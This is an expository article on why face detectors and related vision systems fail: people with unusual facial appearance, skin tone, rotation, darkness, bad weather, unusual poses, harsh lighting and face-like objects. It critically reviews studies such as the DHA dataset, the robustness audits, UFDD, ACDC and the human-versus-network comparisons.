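For a detection rate of 65 percent on 1,000 photographs, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000), or 3 percentage points. On 58 photographs it is 12 points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 53 and 77 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many photographs. For Bard's 38.2 percent on 510 pictures, the margin is about 4 points, but this covers only chance variation in which pictures were sampled. It doesn't cover bias from the way Borji found them, and a larger set from the same web pages would have the same bias. Several faces in one photograph also provide less evidence than the same number of faces in separate photographs, because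 one patch of harsh light can hide all of them.

Comparisons need even more pictures, since both rates are uncertain. If a detector finds 80 percent of the faces in 58 ordinary photographs and 65 percent in 58 atypical ones, the margin of error on the 15-point difference is 16 points, so there may be no real difference. Measuring a gap between 70 and 65 percent with a margin of 5 points takes about 670 photographs of each kind. Photographing the same people in both conditions usually reduces that number, because differences between people then largely cancel out.

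## Faces missed because the person looks unusual

A detector can miss a face in a sharp, well-lit portrait if the person has a rare genetic condition, burn scars or heavy facial tattoos. In *Evaluation of Human and Machine Face Detection*, Gurkan and Suchow (2021) tested nine detectors on 1,000 photographs of people whose appearance is rare in face datasets.

### The Distinctive Human Appearance dataset

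Gurkan and Suchow's Distinctive Human Appearance dataset (DHA) contains 420 photographs of people from 25 cultural groups, 267 of people with one of 25 genetic disorders, 135 of people with body modifications, 120 of followers of three fashion trends and 58 of people injured in severe accidents. They searched the web by hand for each group, and the numbers mostly reflect how easy the pictures were to find. Travel photographers publish many portraits, while medical photographs are scarce because of privacy. "Distinctive" here means rare in datasets, since many people in the largest group presumably look ordinary where they live.

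Gurkan and Suchow cropped each picture to a single face. They wanted appearance to be the only difficulty, so they chose high-resolution pictures with little variation in pose and, by their account, nothing covering the face. Ten online workers drew a box around each face, and the median position of each side defined the ground-truth box. A detector scored a hit if its box had an IoU above 0.5 with the ground-truth box.

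| Detector | Kind | Detection rate | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 95% | 0.82 |
| Amazon Rekognition | commercial service | 95% | 0.81 |
| S3FD | neural network | 91% | 0.80 |
| MTCNN | neural network | 77% | 0.75 |
| RetinaFace | neural network | 65% | 0.82 |
| Dlib | hand-designed features | 65% | 0.68 |
| Google Cloud Vision | commercial service | 58% | 0.55 |
| Microsoft Azure | commercial service | 57% | 0.65 |
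| MobileNet-SSD | neural network | 49% | 0.76 |
| Viola–Jones | hand-designed features | 34% | 0.65 |

*Results on the DHA photographs, from Gurkan and Suchow.*

The 95 percent for people measures how often they agreed on where a face ends, so it doesn't mean that they overlooked one face in 20. Each worker drew a box around a face, and Gurkan and Suchow compared that box with the median of all ten workers' boxes, including the worker's own.

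The workers agreed least on pictures of women wearing burkas, with a mean IoU of only 0.51. These pictures also contradict the claim that nothing covers the faces. Some workers drew a box around the visible part of the face, and others around the whole face as they imagined it under the cloth. Suppose five workers box a whole face 140 pixels tall, and the other five box only a 35-pixel-tall strip of the same width, starting 35 pixels from the top. The median box is then 87.5 pixels tall, which matches neither group's boxes. Its IoU is 0.63 with the whole-face boxes, which count as hits, and 0.40 with the strips, which count as misses. If a detector outlined the strip perfectly, its box would also count as a miss.

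### Do detectors fail on these faces in general?

Gurkan and Suchow conclude that face detectors don't generalise well to such diverse appearances. This is true of several detectors they tested, but Rekognition's boxes matched the median as often as people's did, and S3FD was only 4 points behind. With 1,000 photographs, chance explains only about 3 points either way, so the differences between the best and worst detectors are real. Automatic detectors could therefore find most of these faces, even with 2021 technology.

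The published versions of S3FD and RetinaFace were both trained on WIDER FACE. If Gurkan and Suchow used those versions, the two networks' results differed by 26 points even though they learned from the same photographs. In that case, the rarity of these faces in the training set can't fully explain RetinaFace's misses, because S3FD had the same disadvantage.

The table also combines two different failures. When RetinaFace reported a face, it placed the box as well as people did, with a mean IoU of 0.82, and 98 percent of its boxes were correct. But it found only 65 percent of the faces, so it must have reported no face in about a third of the photographs. Google's service had a precision of 74 percent, so about a quarter of its boxes didn't count as hits. Its mean IoU of 0.55 was barely above the threshold, with a small standard deviation of 0.09. A box on the wrong part of the picture would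 have an IoU near zero, so Google's service probably made few of those errors and more often found the face but drew the box differently from the workers.

A box with the same centre as the annotated one, but 35 percent wider and taller, has an IoU of 1 / 1.35², or 0.55. At 42 percent wider and taller, the IoU is just under 0.5, so a detector that always drew such boxes would score zero at a threshold of 0.5, even if it found every face. Gurkan and Suchow point out that Google and Azure might do worse at a slightly stricter threshold. By the same reasoning, they might do much better at a slightly looser one. *Face Detection without Bells and Whistles* (2014) had already attributed the lack of fair comparisons between face detectors partly to the absence of shared annotation rules. One remedy is to rescale each detector's boxes to the annotators' convention before scoring, as the makers of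 WIDER FACE did for older detectors.

This remedy wouldn't help RetinaFace, which often reported no box. Face size might explain some of its misses. Faces in WIDER FACE tend to be small, whereas the average DHA face measures 282 pixels from hairline to chin. A face one standard deviation above that average measures 516 pixels, slightly more than the largest anchor in many detectors. MTCNN is much weaker than RetinaFace on WIDER FACE, but it found 12 percentage points more of the DHA faces. It searches shrunken copies of each picture, so it can find a very large face at a smaller size. This fits the size explanation but doesn't prove it, and it doesn't explain why S3FD did so well. A researcher could test the explanation by running RetinaFace again on the photographs at half and a quarter of their size. If it found the missing faces, their unusual appearance would not have been the main problem.

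The study also has no matched set of ordinary portraits, so it is unclear how much of RetinaFace's 35 percent miss rate comes from the people's appearance rather than the crop, face size or software settings.

Gurkan and Suchow also don't give detection rates for the five groups. One detector could find 65 percent of the faces in every group. Another could find 90 percent of the 540 people in the cultural and fashion groups but only 36 percent of the 460 people with genetic disorders, injuries or body modifications. Both would find about 65 percent of all 1,000 faces, even though the second would be far worse for people with facial differences.

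Researchers can request the pictures, boxes and descriptions of the groups, but no one seems to have published a test of newer detectors on them. The three detectors in the 2026 comparison on newborns also date from 2021 or earlier. The DHA results are therefore good evidence that some detectors widely used in 2021 missed many of these faces, but weak evidence about why they missed them or how current products perform.

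### When an automated check rejects a real face

People with facial differences often report that automated checks refuse them. A missed face is one possible cause, but detection is only the first step of most checks. The software may then locate landmarks such as the eyes, judge whether the photograph is usable, test whether a live person is in front of the camera (a liveness check), and compare the face with an identity photograph (matching). The user may see much the same refusal whichever step fails.

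Even when the software finds the face, it may get the landmarks wrong. Gurkan and Suchow compared Rekognition and MTCNN on five landmarks and measured the error relative to the size of the face box. Rekognition's average error was 15.9 percent and MTCNN's was 6.4 percent. For a box 170 by 280 pixels, that is about 35 pixels for Rekognition, which could put an eye on the cheek, and 14 for MTCNN. The comparison favours MTCNN because it probably missed many of the hardest faces, so those faces didn't count towards its error.

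Photo-quality checks can reject a face that the software has located correctly. Biometric Update's *Paravision launches ISO/ICAO face image quality suite for travel and border systems* describes a product that scores framing, pose and gaze, lighting, expression, face visibility and background. Its expression check tests whether the expression is neutral and whether the eyes and mouth are open. Someone with a permanently swollen eyelid could fail such a check in every photograph.

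Some people with facial differences reported problems with photo software in *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024), a survey by Face Equality International, an alliance of organisations that campaign for them. One respondent said that passport photo booths never work because one eye is smaller and looks closed. Another, who has permanent swelling, reported being told to open both eyes and not wink. In both cases, the software apparently found the face but rejected the photo in a quality check.

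The best-documented refusal came from a liveness check. In July 2023, according to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*, Pragya Prasun, an acid-attack survivor, tried to open an account at an ICICI Bank branch in India, but staff insisted that she blink for the camera, which she could not do. "KYC" stands for "know your customer", the identity checks that banks and telephone companies must carry out. Prasun and other acid-attack survivors complained to India's Supreme Court that the blinking requirement had kept them from opening a bank account and buying a SIM card (Mahadevan, 2025, *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*). They asked for alternatives such as other facial movements or voice recognition. On 30 April 2025, the court ruled that the authorities must make digital identity checks accessible to people with disabilities (Simte, 2025, *Access Denied?*). A better face detector would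 not have helped Prasun, because the check required a movement that her injuries prevented.

Caoimhe Reddy, a London woman with facial paralysis, described a similar problem in a recent interview, LBC's *AI is making me invisible*. To check her right to work, a company asked her to scan her passport and submit a picture of herself smiling. One side of her face doesn't move, so she couldn't produce the required smile. Nothing in her account suggests that the software failed to find her face. She also has trouble with Face ID, Apple's phone-unlocking system, and with automatic passport gates. She attributes this to matching, because her face now looks and moves differently from the face in her photograph. This is plausible, but neither Apple nor a border agency confirms it in the LBC report.

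Several cases in the survey also look like matching failures. One respondent couldn't register with a telehealth company because the software didn't match them to their ID photo. After a failure at an American airport, a border officer called a colleague to help decide whether the respondent's face matched the document. Another respondent's photo app sorted their pictures into about five different people, although they thought changes such as a new haircut had contributed. A facial difference can also make matching easier. One respondent found that a photo app recognised them more reliably than it recognised other people, probably because of their birthmark.

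Only a few reports suggest that detection itself failed. One respondent said that social media filters didn't detect their face. Another said that identity apps didn't accept their face as real when they applied for a job, which could be a detection failure but sounds more like a failed liveness check. A third regularly wears gauze on part of their face, and that part sometimes appears sunken or missing in video meetings. This looks like a segmentation error, in which the software treated the gauze as background and blurred it.

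The survey can't show how common these failures are. Face Equality International recruited respondents through social media and partner organisations and received 60 usable responses. People who have had trouble are more likely to answer such a survey. Among those who had used passport gates, 12 percent said the gates had never worked for them and 27 percent said they always worked. There was no comparison group, and passport gates also reject people without facial differences. The organisation acknowledges these limits and adds that respondents often couldn't tell whether their face or an unrelated technical fault was to blame. It found hints that people whose condition affects how their face moves had more trouble in several settings, possibly because of liveness checks, but the numbers were too small to be sure.

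Companies could answer many of these questions by recording which step rejected each person and telling the user. A "no face found" error may need a better detector, while "please open your eyes" needs a different rule or a human who can overrule the software.

### Skin tone, age and gender presentation

Primlani, a doctoral researcher at Northumbria University, describes in *Facial recognition* how she tested a prototype that guessed people's age and gender from a laptop camera. It guessed her age correctly but detected no face when her colleague, who was from Africa, sat in front of it. They tried turning on the lights. A single case can't show whether the software was trained on too few dark-skinned faces or the picture was too dark.

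In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences in three commercial services (Rekognition, Azure and Google) and three academic detectors (MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face). They took 66,662 photographs from four datasets, limiting the number from each combination of demographic groups so that the largest groups would not dominate. They made 75 altered copies of each photograph, using the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five strengths. With the originals, this came to 5,066,312 images for each detector.

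Corrupting the images generally changed the detectors' output more for people who were older, masculine-presenting, darker-skinned or dimly lit. The commercial services as a group withstood corruption better than the academic detectors, but their differences between demographic groups were generally no smaller.

This audit measured how much corruption changes a detector's output, not how many faces it misses. The datasets had no suitable ground truth, so Dooley and colleagues used each detector's output on the clean photograph as the correct answer. If a detector finds 95 of 100 lighter-skinned faces and 60 of 100 darker-skinned faces in clean photographs, and exactly the same faces after corruption, both groups get a perfect score despite the 35-point gap. The test isolates the effect of corruption, as intended, but a detector can do well on it and still miss many people in ordinary photographs.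 The corruptions are also artificial, so the results apply only indirectly to unaltered photographs taken in poor conditions.

*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), an earlier paper by the same group, used video frames of actors whose skin had been rated on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six steps from lightest to darkest. The average error from corruption was 8.5 percent for the lighter half of the scale and 9.7 percent, or about one-seventh more, for the darker half. Among masculine-presenting people aged 19 to 45, the darker-skinned group had 35 percent more errors. The two papers come from one project and share much of their method, so they don't independently confirm each other.

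### Training data or exposure?

Under-representation is the usual explanation for the skin-tone gap. In four of the six well-known face datasets that Gurkan and Suchow list, darker-skinned people make up only 12 to 19 percent of the faces. But researchers mostly use these datasets for recognising people or their attributes, so the figures don't show what detectors learned from. Under-representation also doesn't explain the gender results well. Masculine-presenting people had more errors in the audit, even though men make up between 42 and 77 percent of the faces in the six datasets.

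Exposure could make detectors miss darker faces more often even if the training data were perfectly balanced. A detector depends on differences in brightness, such as the difference between a cheek and the shadow beside the nose. Suppose the shadow receives 30 percent less light than the cheek. If the skin reflects 40 percent of the light, the brightness values are 40 and 28, a difference of 12. If it reflects 10 percent, they are 10 and 7, a difference of 3. With random camera noise of 1.5 on the same scale, the difference is eight times the noise on the lighter face but only twice the noise on the darker one. In half the light, the difference is still four times the noise on the lighter face, but it only equals the noise on the darker one.

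These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a corruption audit can't easily separate the two explanations. Adding the same amount of digital noise to both pictures hides the weaker edges first, even if the detector has learned equally well from both kinds of face. In the 2021 audit, dim light raised the error rate for both lighter and darker skin, so light matters. But the lighting ratings describe the light around the person, and two people in the same room can differ greatly in brightness and contrast in the picture.

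Separating the effects of exposure and under-representation in the training data would take two experiments. In the first, a photographer would take several pictures of each person, changing only the exposure, and researchers would compare the groups at equal facial contrast. If the skin-tone gap disappeared, exposure would be the main cause. In the second, researchers would train the same detector several times with different shares of darker-skinned faces, keeping the number of pictures and the range of exposures the same. If the gap shrank as the share rose, under-representation would be at least part of the cause. Both causes could contribute, and they need different remedies because more varied training data can't restore an edge that the camera never recorded.

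## Unusual poses, camera angles and lighting

A face detector can miss anyone's face if the light is too dim, the head is at an odd angle, there is a raindrop on the lens or a lamp is held under the chin. Developers can imitate some of these conditions, but not all, by editing ordinary training pictures.

### What each change does to the pixels

Turning a camera on its side changes the direction of the edges in a photograph but hardly changes the colours. The brows, eyes and mouth of an upright face are roughly horizontal, and a network that has learned only from upright faces may not respond to the same features when they are vertical. The bounding box also changes shape. A face 100 pixels wide and 140 tall fills a box 140 wide and 100 tall when it lies on its side. If a detector centres an upright 100 by 140 box on that face, the IoU is 10,000 / 18,000, or 0.56, just above the usual 0.5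 threshold for a correct detection.

When a head turns to full profile, one eye and half the mouth are hidden, and an ear and the side of the jaw come into view. Rearranging the pixels of a frontal picture can't produce a profile, because that picture doesn't show the side of the head.

Distance and lenses also change a face's proportions. In a selfie taken at 30 cm, the ears are about 12 cm further from the lens than the tip of the nose, so the camera magnifies the nose 1.4 times as much as the ears. At 3 m, the ratio is only 1.04. Wide-angle lenses often add barrel distortion, which in a simple model moves a point at distance *r* from the picture's centre to

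*r* × (1 + *k r*²), with *k* below zero.

If *r* is 1 at the edge of the picture and *k* is −0.1, a small face at the edge shrinks by 30 percent along the line to the centre but by only 10 percent at right angles to that line, so it looks squashed.

In low light, the main problem is noise. If a pixel collects *N* particles of light on average, the count varies randomly by about √*N*. Suppose a pixel on a cheek collects 10,000 particles and one in the shadow beside it collects 9,000. The difference of 1,000 is ten times the noise of about 100. With a hundredth of the light, the difference and the noise are both about 10. Brightening the picture afterwards multiplies both by the same factor, so it doesn't make the edge between cheek and shadow easier to detect.

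Hard light from an unusual direction can reverse the light and dark areas of a face. The brightness of a matt surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the direction it faces and the direction of the light. If one patch of skin is tilted 30 degrees upwards and another 30 degrees downwards, a lamp 45 degrees above the camera gives them relative brightnesses of 0.97 and 0.26. A lamp 45 degrees below the camera swaps these values, while the face's outline stays the same. Hard light from the side adds a false edge, a sharp line down the face where the light stops.

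Developers try to prepare networks for such changes by augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training pictures. In *Neonatal Face and Facial Landmark Detection from Video Recordings*, Grooby, Sitaula and colleagues (2023) used a fairly ordinary recipe. They mirrored half the pictures, shifted and resized them by up to 10 percent, and changed their brightness and colour saturation by up to 10 percent. This covers mirror images and small differences in exposure, but not rotation, which would be easy to add, or a hundredfold loss of light. Changing the brightness of a whole picture also can't swap the bright and dark sides of a nose.

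Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, found that networks trained on rotated pictures do well on objects turned within the picture plane but still have trouble with objects turned in depth. Developers would need a very large number of real pictures from unusual angles to cover rotation in depth.

### Rotated faces

In *Real-Time Rotation-Invariant Face Detection with Progressive Calibration Networks*, Shi, Shan and colleagues (2018) took 2,845 news photographs with 5,171 labelled faces and rotated each photograph 90 degrees left, 90 degrees right and 180 degrees. They trained several detectors on faces rotated to all angles, then measured the share of faces each one found when its threshold allowed 100 false alarms over the whole set. Faster R-CNN, a large general-purpose detector, found 87.0 percent of the faces in the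 upright photographs and 85.2 to 86.5 percent in the rotated ones.

The team's own, much smaller detector did slightly better, with 87.8 percent for upright pictures and at least 87.1 percent for the rest. It straightens each candidate face in three stages. The first stage turns the candidate by 180 degrees if it judges the face to be upside down. The second stage gives it a quarter turn left or right, or leaves it as it is. The last stage handles faces within 45 degrees of upright and estimates the remaining angle.

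Suitable training or design can nearly solve the problem of rotation in the picture plane. But Shi and colleagues tested their upright-face detector only by running it four times on turned copies of each picture or by having another network straighten the faces first, so their figures don't show how much rotation reduces such a detector's performance without this help. Their main test also turns whole photographs, so the faces still match their surroundings, unlike the face of a gymnast hanging upside down in an upright gym. However, the team's own detector also did well on 370 real photographs, collected from WIDER FACE, that contain 987 rotated faces.

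Grooby and colleagues tested ready-made face detectors on 89 pictures of newborns, most of them from hospitals, where babies lie at all angles to the camera. RetinaFace reported no face in 19 of the pictures (21.3 percent). When the team ran it on each picture at rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and kept the box with the highest confidence score, the number of pictures with no reported face fell to two.

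RetinaFace's extra boxes were accurate, even though four attempts give more chances of a false alarm. Before the change, 68 of its 70 boxes had an IoU above 0.5 with the true face, and afterwards all 87 did. Because the babies, the light and the medical equipment were the same in both runs, orientation must have caused most of these misses. The set is small, but the studies of unusual facial appearance lack this kind of matched comparison.

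The effect depends heavily on the detector. YOLOv7Face, which was also trained on WIDER FACE, placed a correct box in all 89 pictures without any rotation, though it took more than seven times as long as RetinaFace. MTCNN found no face in 77.5 percent of them. Grooby and colleagues accepted boxes with a confidence of only 5 percent, so the detectors would probably have missed more faces at a more usual threshold.

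Training on pictures of newborns also helps. *InfantFace*, the 2026 comparison of general detectors on newborns, also presents a new detector, which reached an AP50 of 0.87 on newborns before it had trained on any hospital pictures of them. After fine-tuning on 1,026 pictures of 56 newborns, it reached 0.96 on 57 others from the same research project. Poses, light and feeding tubes vary together in these pictures, so the gain can't be credited to any one of them. The gain may not carry over to other hospitals, since an earlier detector trained on 36 infants fell from 99 percent accuracy to 62.7 percent on 14 infants from a separate dataset.

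### Faces in the dark

The standard test for low light is DARK FACE, a set of 6,000 annotated photographs taken at night on streets, bridges and overpasses, in parks and around teaching buildings. *Advancing Image Understanding in Poor Visibility Environments* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a public competition. The winning entry scored below 65 percent average precision, even though contestants had low-light pictures to train on.

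Recent published scores are lower because most researchers now use DARK FACE for harder tests or to compare methods of brightening pictures. *From Enhancement to Understanding* (2025) lists a score of 28.0 percent for DAI-Net, a training method that uses no real night-time faces. DAI-Net artificially darkens daytime pictures and trains the network to separate the colour of a surface from the light on it, so that it describes the bright and dark versions of a picture alike. The detector used was DSFD, which scores far higher on WIDER FACE. Darkness may not explain the whole gap, since faces in street scenes are also often small. *QRetinex-Net* (2025) replaced the step that separates light from surface and gained another 1.2 points.

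Brightening the picture before detection is the other common approach. *TSCnet* (2025) reached 39.4 percent this way with DSFD, the best result among the methods it compared. But a picture that looks better to people isn't always better for a detector. In the tests of *DI-Retinex* (2024), some methods brightened the scene but lowered detection accuracy because they also added noise and artefacts. *Self-DACE++* (2026) found that strong noise removal can also hurt detection, because it smooths away fine detail that RetinaFace needs. A version that kept more of the texture gave better detections.

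*Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) found that YOLOv8, a newer detector, still missed faces in the dark parts of the original pictures. The paper's brightening method recovered some of them. For every method in the comparison, AP fell substantially when the required IoU rose from 0.5 to 0.7, so the boxes around detected faces often fit poorly.

The results from 2019, 2025 and 2026 all show that darkness remains a serious problem for face detectors, including ones whose developers prepared them for it. The scores can't be ranked against each other because the teams used different detectors, training pictures and overlap thresholds. For example, *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) counted a detection as correct only if its IoU was at least 0.6.

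### Weather, blur and dirty lenses

*Pushing the Limits of Unconstrained Face Detection* (Nada, Sindagi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Unconstrained Face Detection Dataset (UFDD), collected by searching the web for phrases such as "rain + faces". It has about 6,400 pictures and 10,897 annotated faces. The pictures include 680 with snow, 628 with rain, 612 with extreme brightness or darkness, 517 with blur, 442 with haze and 95 taken through a dirty or wet lens or a window. Another 3,450 contain no human face and test for false alarms.

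The conditions damage a picture in different ways. Rain adds bright streaks, which are edges that don't belong to the face. Snowflakes cover parts of it. Blur removes fine detail, and a water drop on the lens throws one region out of focus while its neighbour stays sharp. Haze reduces contrast according to a simple formula,

observed brightness = *t* × true brightness + (1 − *t*) × brightness of the haze,

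where *t* is the share of light that gets through. If *t* is 0.3, two points that differ by 100 brightness levels in clear air differ by only 30 in haze.

Nada and colleagues ran four detectors trained on WIDER FACE, then retrained three of them on copies of the dataset with artificial rain, snow, blur, lens dirt and changes of brightness.

| Detector | Trained on WIDER FACE | Same, without the faceless pictures | Trained on altered WIDER FACE |
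|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 52.1 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
| SSH | 69.5 | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| S3FD | 72.5 | 76.1 | – |
| HR-ER | 74.2 | 76.7 | 76.2 |

*AP in percent on UFDD. The middle column leaves out the 3,450 pictures without human faces.*

False alarms on the pictures without faces account for only 2.5 to 4.3 points of the loss. Training on the altered pictures recovered 2.0 to 3.6 points, so imitating bad weather helps a little. None of these pictures had artificial haze, because computing it requires knowing how much light gets through at each point, which WIDER FACE doesn't include.

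Haze and dirty lenses harmed detection most. Nada and colleagues say this is probably because these conditions degrade the picture severely and WIDER FACE contains few examples of them, but their experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The result for dirty lenses comes from only 95 pictures. They had no photographs of the same people in clear weather for comparison, so part of the loss could come from crowds, small faces or odd angles.

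HR-ER, which runs separate detectors for different face sizes, was the best of the four on UFDD even though SSH and S3FD beat it on WIDER FACE, so a higher benchmark score didn't guarantee better results in bad conditions. All these scores are from 2018, before RetinaFace and MogFace, and may not reflect how well current detectors perform. UFDD also doesn't test barrel distortion, since its lens category covers only things in front of the lens.

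### Street scenes at night and in bad weather

The best-known segmentation test of this kind is ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes it as a set of GoPro pictures of Swiss cities, motorways and countryside, with 1,000 each taken in fog, rain and snow and 1,006 at night. It tests semantic segmentation with 19 categories, such as road, person and car. *ICM* (2026) reports that 1,600 of the 4,006 pictures are for training, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

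*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) trained the same strong segmentation model twice, once on clear-weather pictures only and once on pictures from all conditions.

| Training pictures | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather only | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 | 78.6 |
| All conditions | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 | 78.8 |

*Mean IoU in percent on the ACDC validation pictures.*

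The model scored higher in fog than in clear weather, even though it had seen no fog in training. This is probably because the foggy pictures happen to show simpler scenes, so small differences between the columns may not be effects of the weather. Rain and snow lowered the model's score little, if at all.

At night, the score falls by about 21 points, far more than differences between scenes seem likely to explain, and training on real night pictures recovers only 4.3 of them. Unfamiliarity with night pictures is therefore at most part of the problem, although ACDC has only about 400 of them for training, and a larger number might help more. Training on artificial night and bad-weather pictures works surprisingly well, raising the night score by 2.7 points, well over half the gain from real night pictures.

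*LiDSeg* (2026), a model designed to need little computation, shows the same weakness, with a mean IoU between 54.9 and 56.0 percent at night. The paper argues that fog, rain and snow are easier because they mostly weaken and scatter red, green and blue light alike, so a network can largely undo the change by rescaling its features. Night lighting changes different parts of the image in different ways. A street lamp turns one patch of road orange, headlights overexpose another, and the pavement between them contains little but noise.

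The people in ACDC are pedestrians and riders, so its scores don't measure how well the same models would outline a gymnast in mid-somersault, whose limbs aren't where a standing person's would be.

### People and networks on objects in unusual poses

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and neural networks on the same pictures of objects turned to odd angles. They had to name the objects, not find or outline them, but the study is valuable because it also controlled how long people looked at the pictures.

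The team chose 3D models of 51 everyday objects, such as a canoe and a corkscrew, and drew each one on an empty background, both upright and in 180 random orientations. EfficientNet, a network that had done especially well on unusual poses, classified the object in every picture. The team used its answers to select 51 upright pictures, 51 rotated ones that EfficientNet got right and 45 that it got wrong. Each question offered two names, the correct one and a wrong one that EfficientNet had rated highly, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

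Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and twelve others for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern of coloured squares followed immediately to limit further processing of the picture. Everyone then repeated the task with unlimited time and took two seconds per picture on average. No one saw the same object in more than one pose.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
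| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

*Percentage of correct choices, from Ollikka and colleagues.*

With unlimited time, people were 32 percentage points more accurate than the image networks on rotated objects. Their lead fell to 21 points at 150 milliseconds and 3 points at 40 milliseconds. These figures understate how much the lead shrank, because guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. If a viewer either recognises the object or guesses blindly, the share of objects recognised is twice the accuracy, minus 100 percent. By that estimate, people recognised 98 percent of the rotated objects with unlimited time, 77 percent at 150 milliseconds and 40 percent at 40 milliseconds,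 while the networks recognised 34 percent.

Selecting pictures by EfficientNet's errors is unfair to other networks, for the same reason as in ImageNet-A. The team therefore also reports results on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet named correctly. On these, the five networks averaged 80.0 percent, and people with unlimited time were almost always right. On the pictures that EfficientNet got wrong, the networks averaged 54.2 percent, little better than guessing. EfficientNet fails on about 14.5 percent of random poses, and weighting the two averages by that rate gives the networks roughly 76 percent on random poses. The selection therefore exaggerates people's lead, but they would still be ahead without it.

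The five networks scored between 91 and 100 percent when the objects were tilted by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain the failures either. But the empty background does remove clues that a real photograph would include, such as the water around a canoe.

People who have only 40 milliseconds score about as well as the networks, but they make different mistakes. The pictures that EfficientNet got wrong were also harder for the other networks, whereas people did equally well on both groups. Ollikka and colleagues measured the similarity of two viewers' errors with

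κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where two viewers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Two viewers who are each right 70 percent of the time would agree on 58 percent of the pictures by chance. If they agree on 79 percent, κ is 0.5. The networks' errors resembled one another's significantly more than they resembled people's. In one case, all the networks took a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall shape. The team suggests that people rely more on structure and networks more on detail, but this comes from looking through examples and not from a separate experiment.

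People may need the extra time for further processing that a network with a single fixed pass can't do, but that explanation needs separate tests. It is complicated by the results for Gemini, because both versions did about as well as people with unlimited time. Nobody outside Google knows exactly why. Google may have trained them on more rotated objects, or even on pictures of these same 3D models, which were available online. Chat models also read the two possible names along with the picture, which might help them reconsider. Changing the wording of the question lowered one Gemini score from 95 to 91 percent.

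These chat models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. The gap in the study did not apply to all AI systems, and newer systems may have narrowed it further. Results on ObjectNet's real photographs also suggest a narrowing gap, since the best encoder has come fairly close to human performance.

### Faces in extreme light

Difficult lighting also confuses people, and a computer model that simulates how light behaves can sometimes do better. In *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to create faces whose expression seems to change when the light comes from the opposite direction. They wrote a program that infers a face's identity and expression by finding the combination of face and lighting that best explains the picture. A second procedure searched for faces and lamp positions that would cause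 the program to make mistakes, in the hope that these would mislead people too.

Only about 10 of 100 searches produced an illusion that the team found compelling. The three best also worked as 3D-printed heads lit with a torch. The other searches failed most often because the program's interpretation of a picture differed from people's. In unusual light, the program inferred the correct parameters more reliably than people did, including from pictures that would have misled a person.

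This is the team's explanation for its failed searches, and the team didn't measure people's accuracy. The program also had a large advantage over an ordinary detector, because it only had to handle a single face under a single lamp and it analyzed the pictures with the same shading rules that had produced them. The finding suggests that extreme light doesn't always destroy the information in a face, but it doesn't show that a detector trained on photographs can use that information.

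Krútilová's pilot study, *Faces from Fragments*, tested detectors on images that resemble faces under extremely hard lighting. Krútilová generated 13 faces with ChatGPT Images 2.0, blurred them slightly, and turned pixels darker than a threshold black and the rest white. This removes all gradual shading, and a shadow on the cheek can merge with dark hair. Twenty people and several computer systems then judged the faces, upside-down copies of them and eight two-tone pictures of objects.

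| Viewer | Upright faces | Upside-down faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.4 | 73.2 | 2.6 |
| CLIP | 100 | 38.5 | 0 |
| Gemini, asked "face or no face" | 100 | 100 | 25.0 |
| Gemini, asked for a description | 100 | 76.9 | 12.5 |
| Two face detectors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Percentage of pictures in which the viewer reported a face, from Krútilová.*

The two detectors, YuNet and an older network that comes with the OpenCV software library, found no faces, even when Krútilová lowered their confidence thresholds. CLIP, a vision-language model that matches pictures to written labels, recognised every upright face. So did Gemini, but how readily it reported a face depended on the question. When Krútilová asked directly, it also reported faces in two of the eight object pictures.

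With only 13 faces, each counts for almost 8 percentage points, so the exact percentages mean little. The difference between 0 and 100 percent is too large to be chance, but it concerns two small detectors and pictures from an image generator. Krútilová concludes only that these detectors, built for photographs, don't transfer to two-tone images. A real face under a single harsh lamp still has some grey tones, skin texture and colour, so the same detectors might find it easily.

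## Objects that look like faces

A wall socket with two round holes above a slot can look like a startled face. Psychologists call this face pareidolia, seeing a face in an object or pattern that has none. If a face detector's task is to find people, it should not report a face in the socket, even though most people would notice one at once.

Missing a socket or coffee stain that looks like a face is an error only if the detector's task includes face-like patterns. People may see a face where the detector does not, but that difference does not by itself show that either response is wrong.

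People who look at such a socket see a face but also know that nobody is there. Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, studied how these two responses unfold over time. They used 32 photographs of objects with an illusory face, 32 of similar objects without one, and 32 of human faces. Online raters scored the photographs from 0 to 10 for how easily they could see a face in them. The averages were 6.3 for the illusory faces, 0.7 for the similar objects and 10.0 for the human faces.

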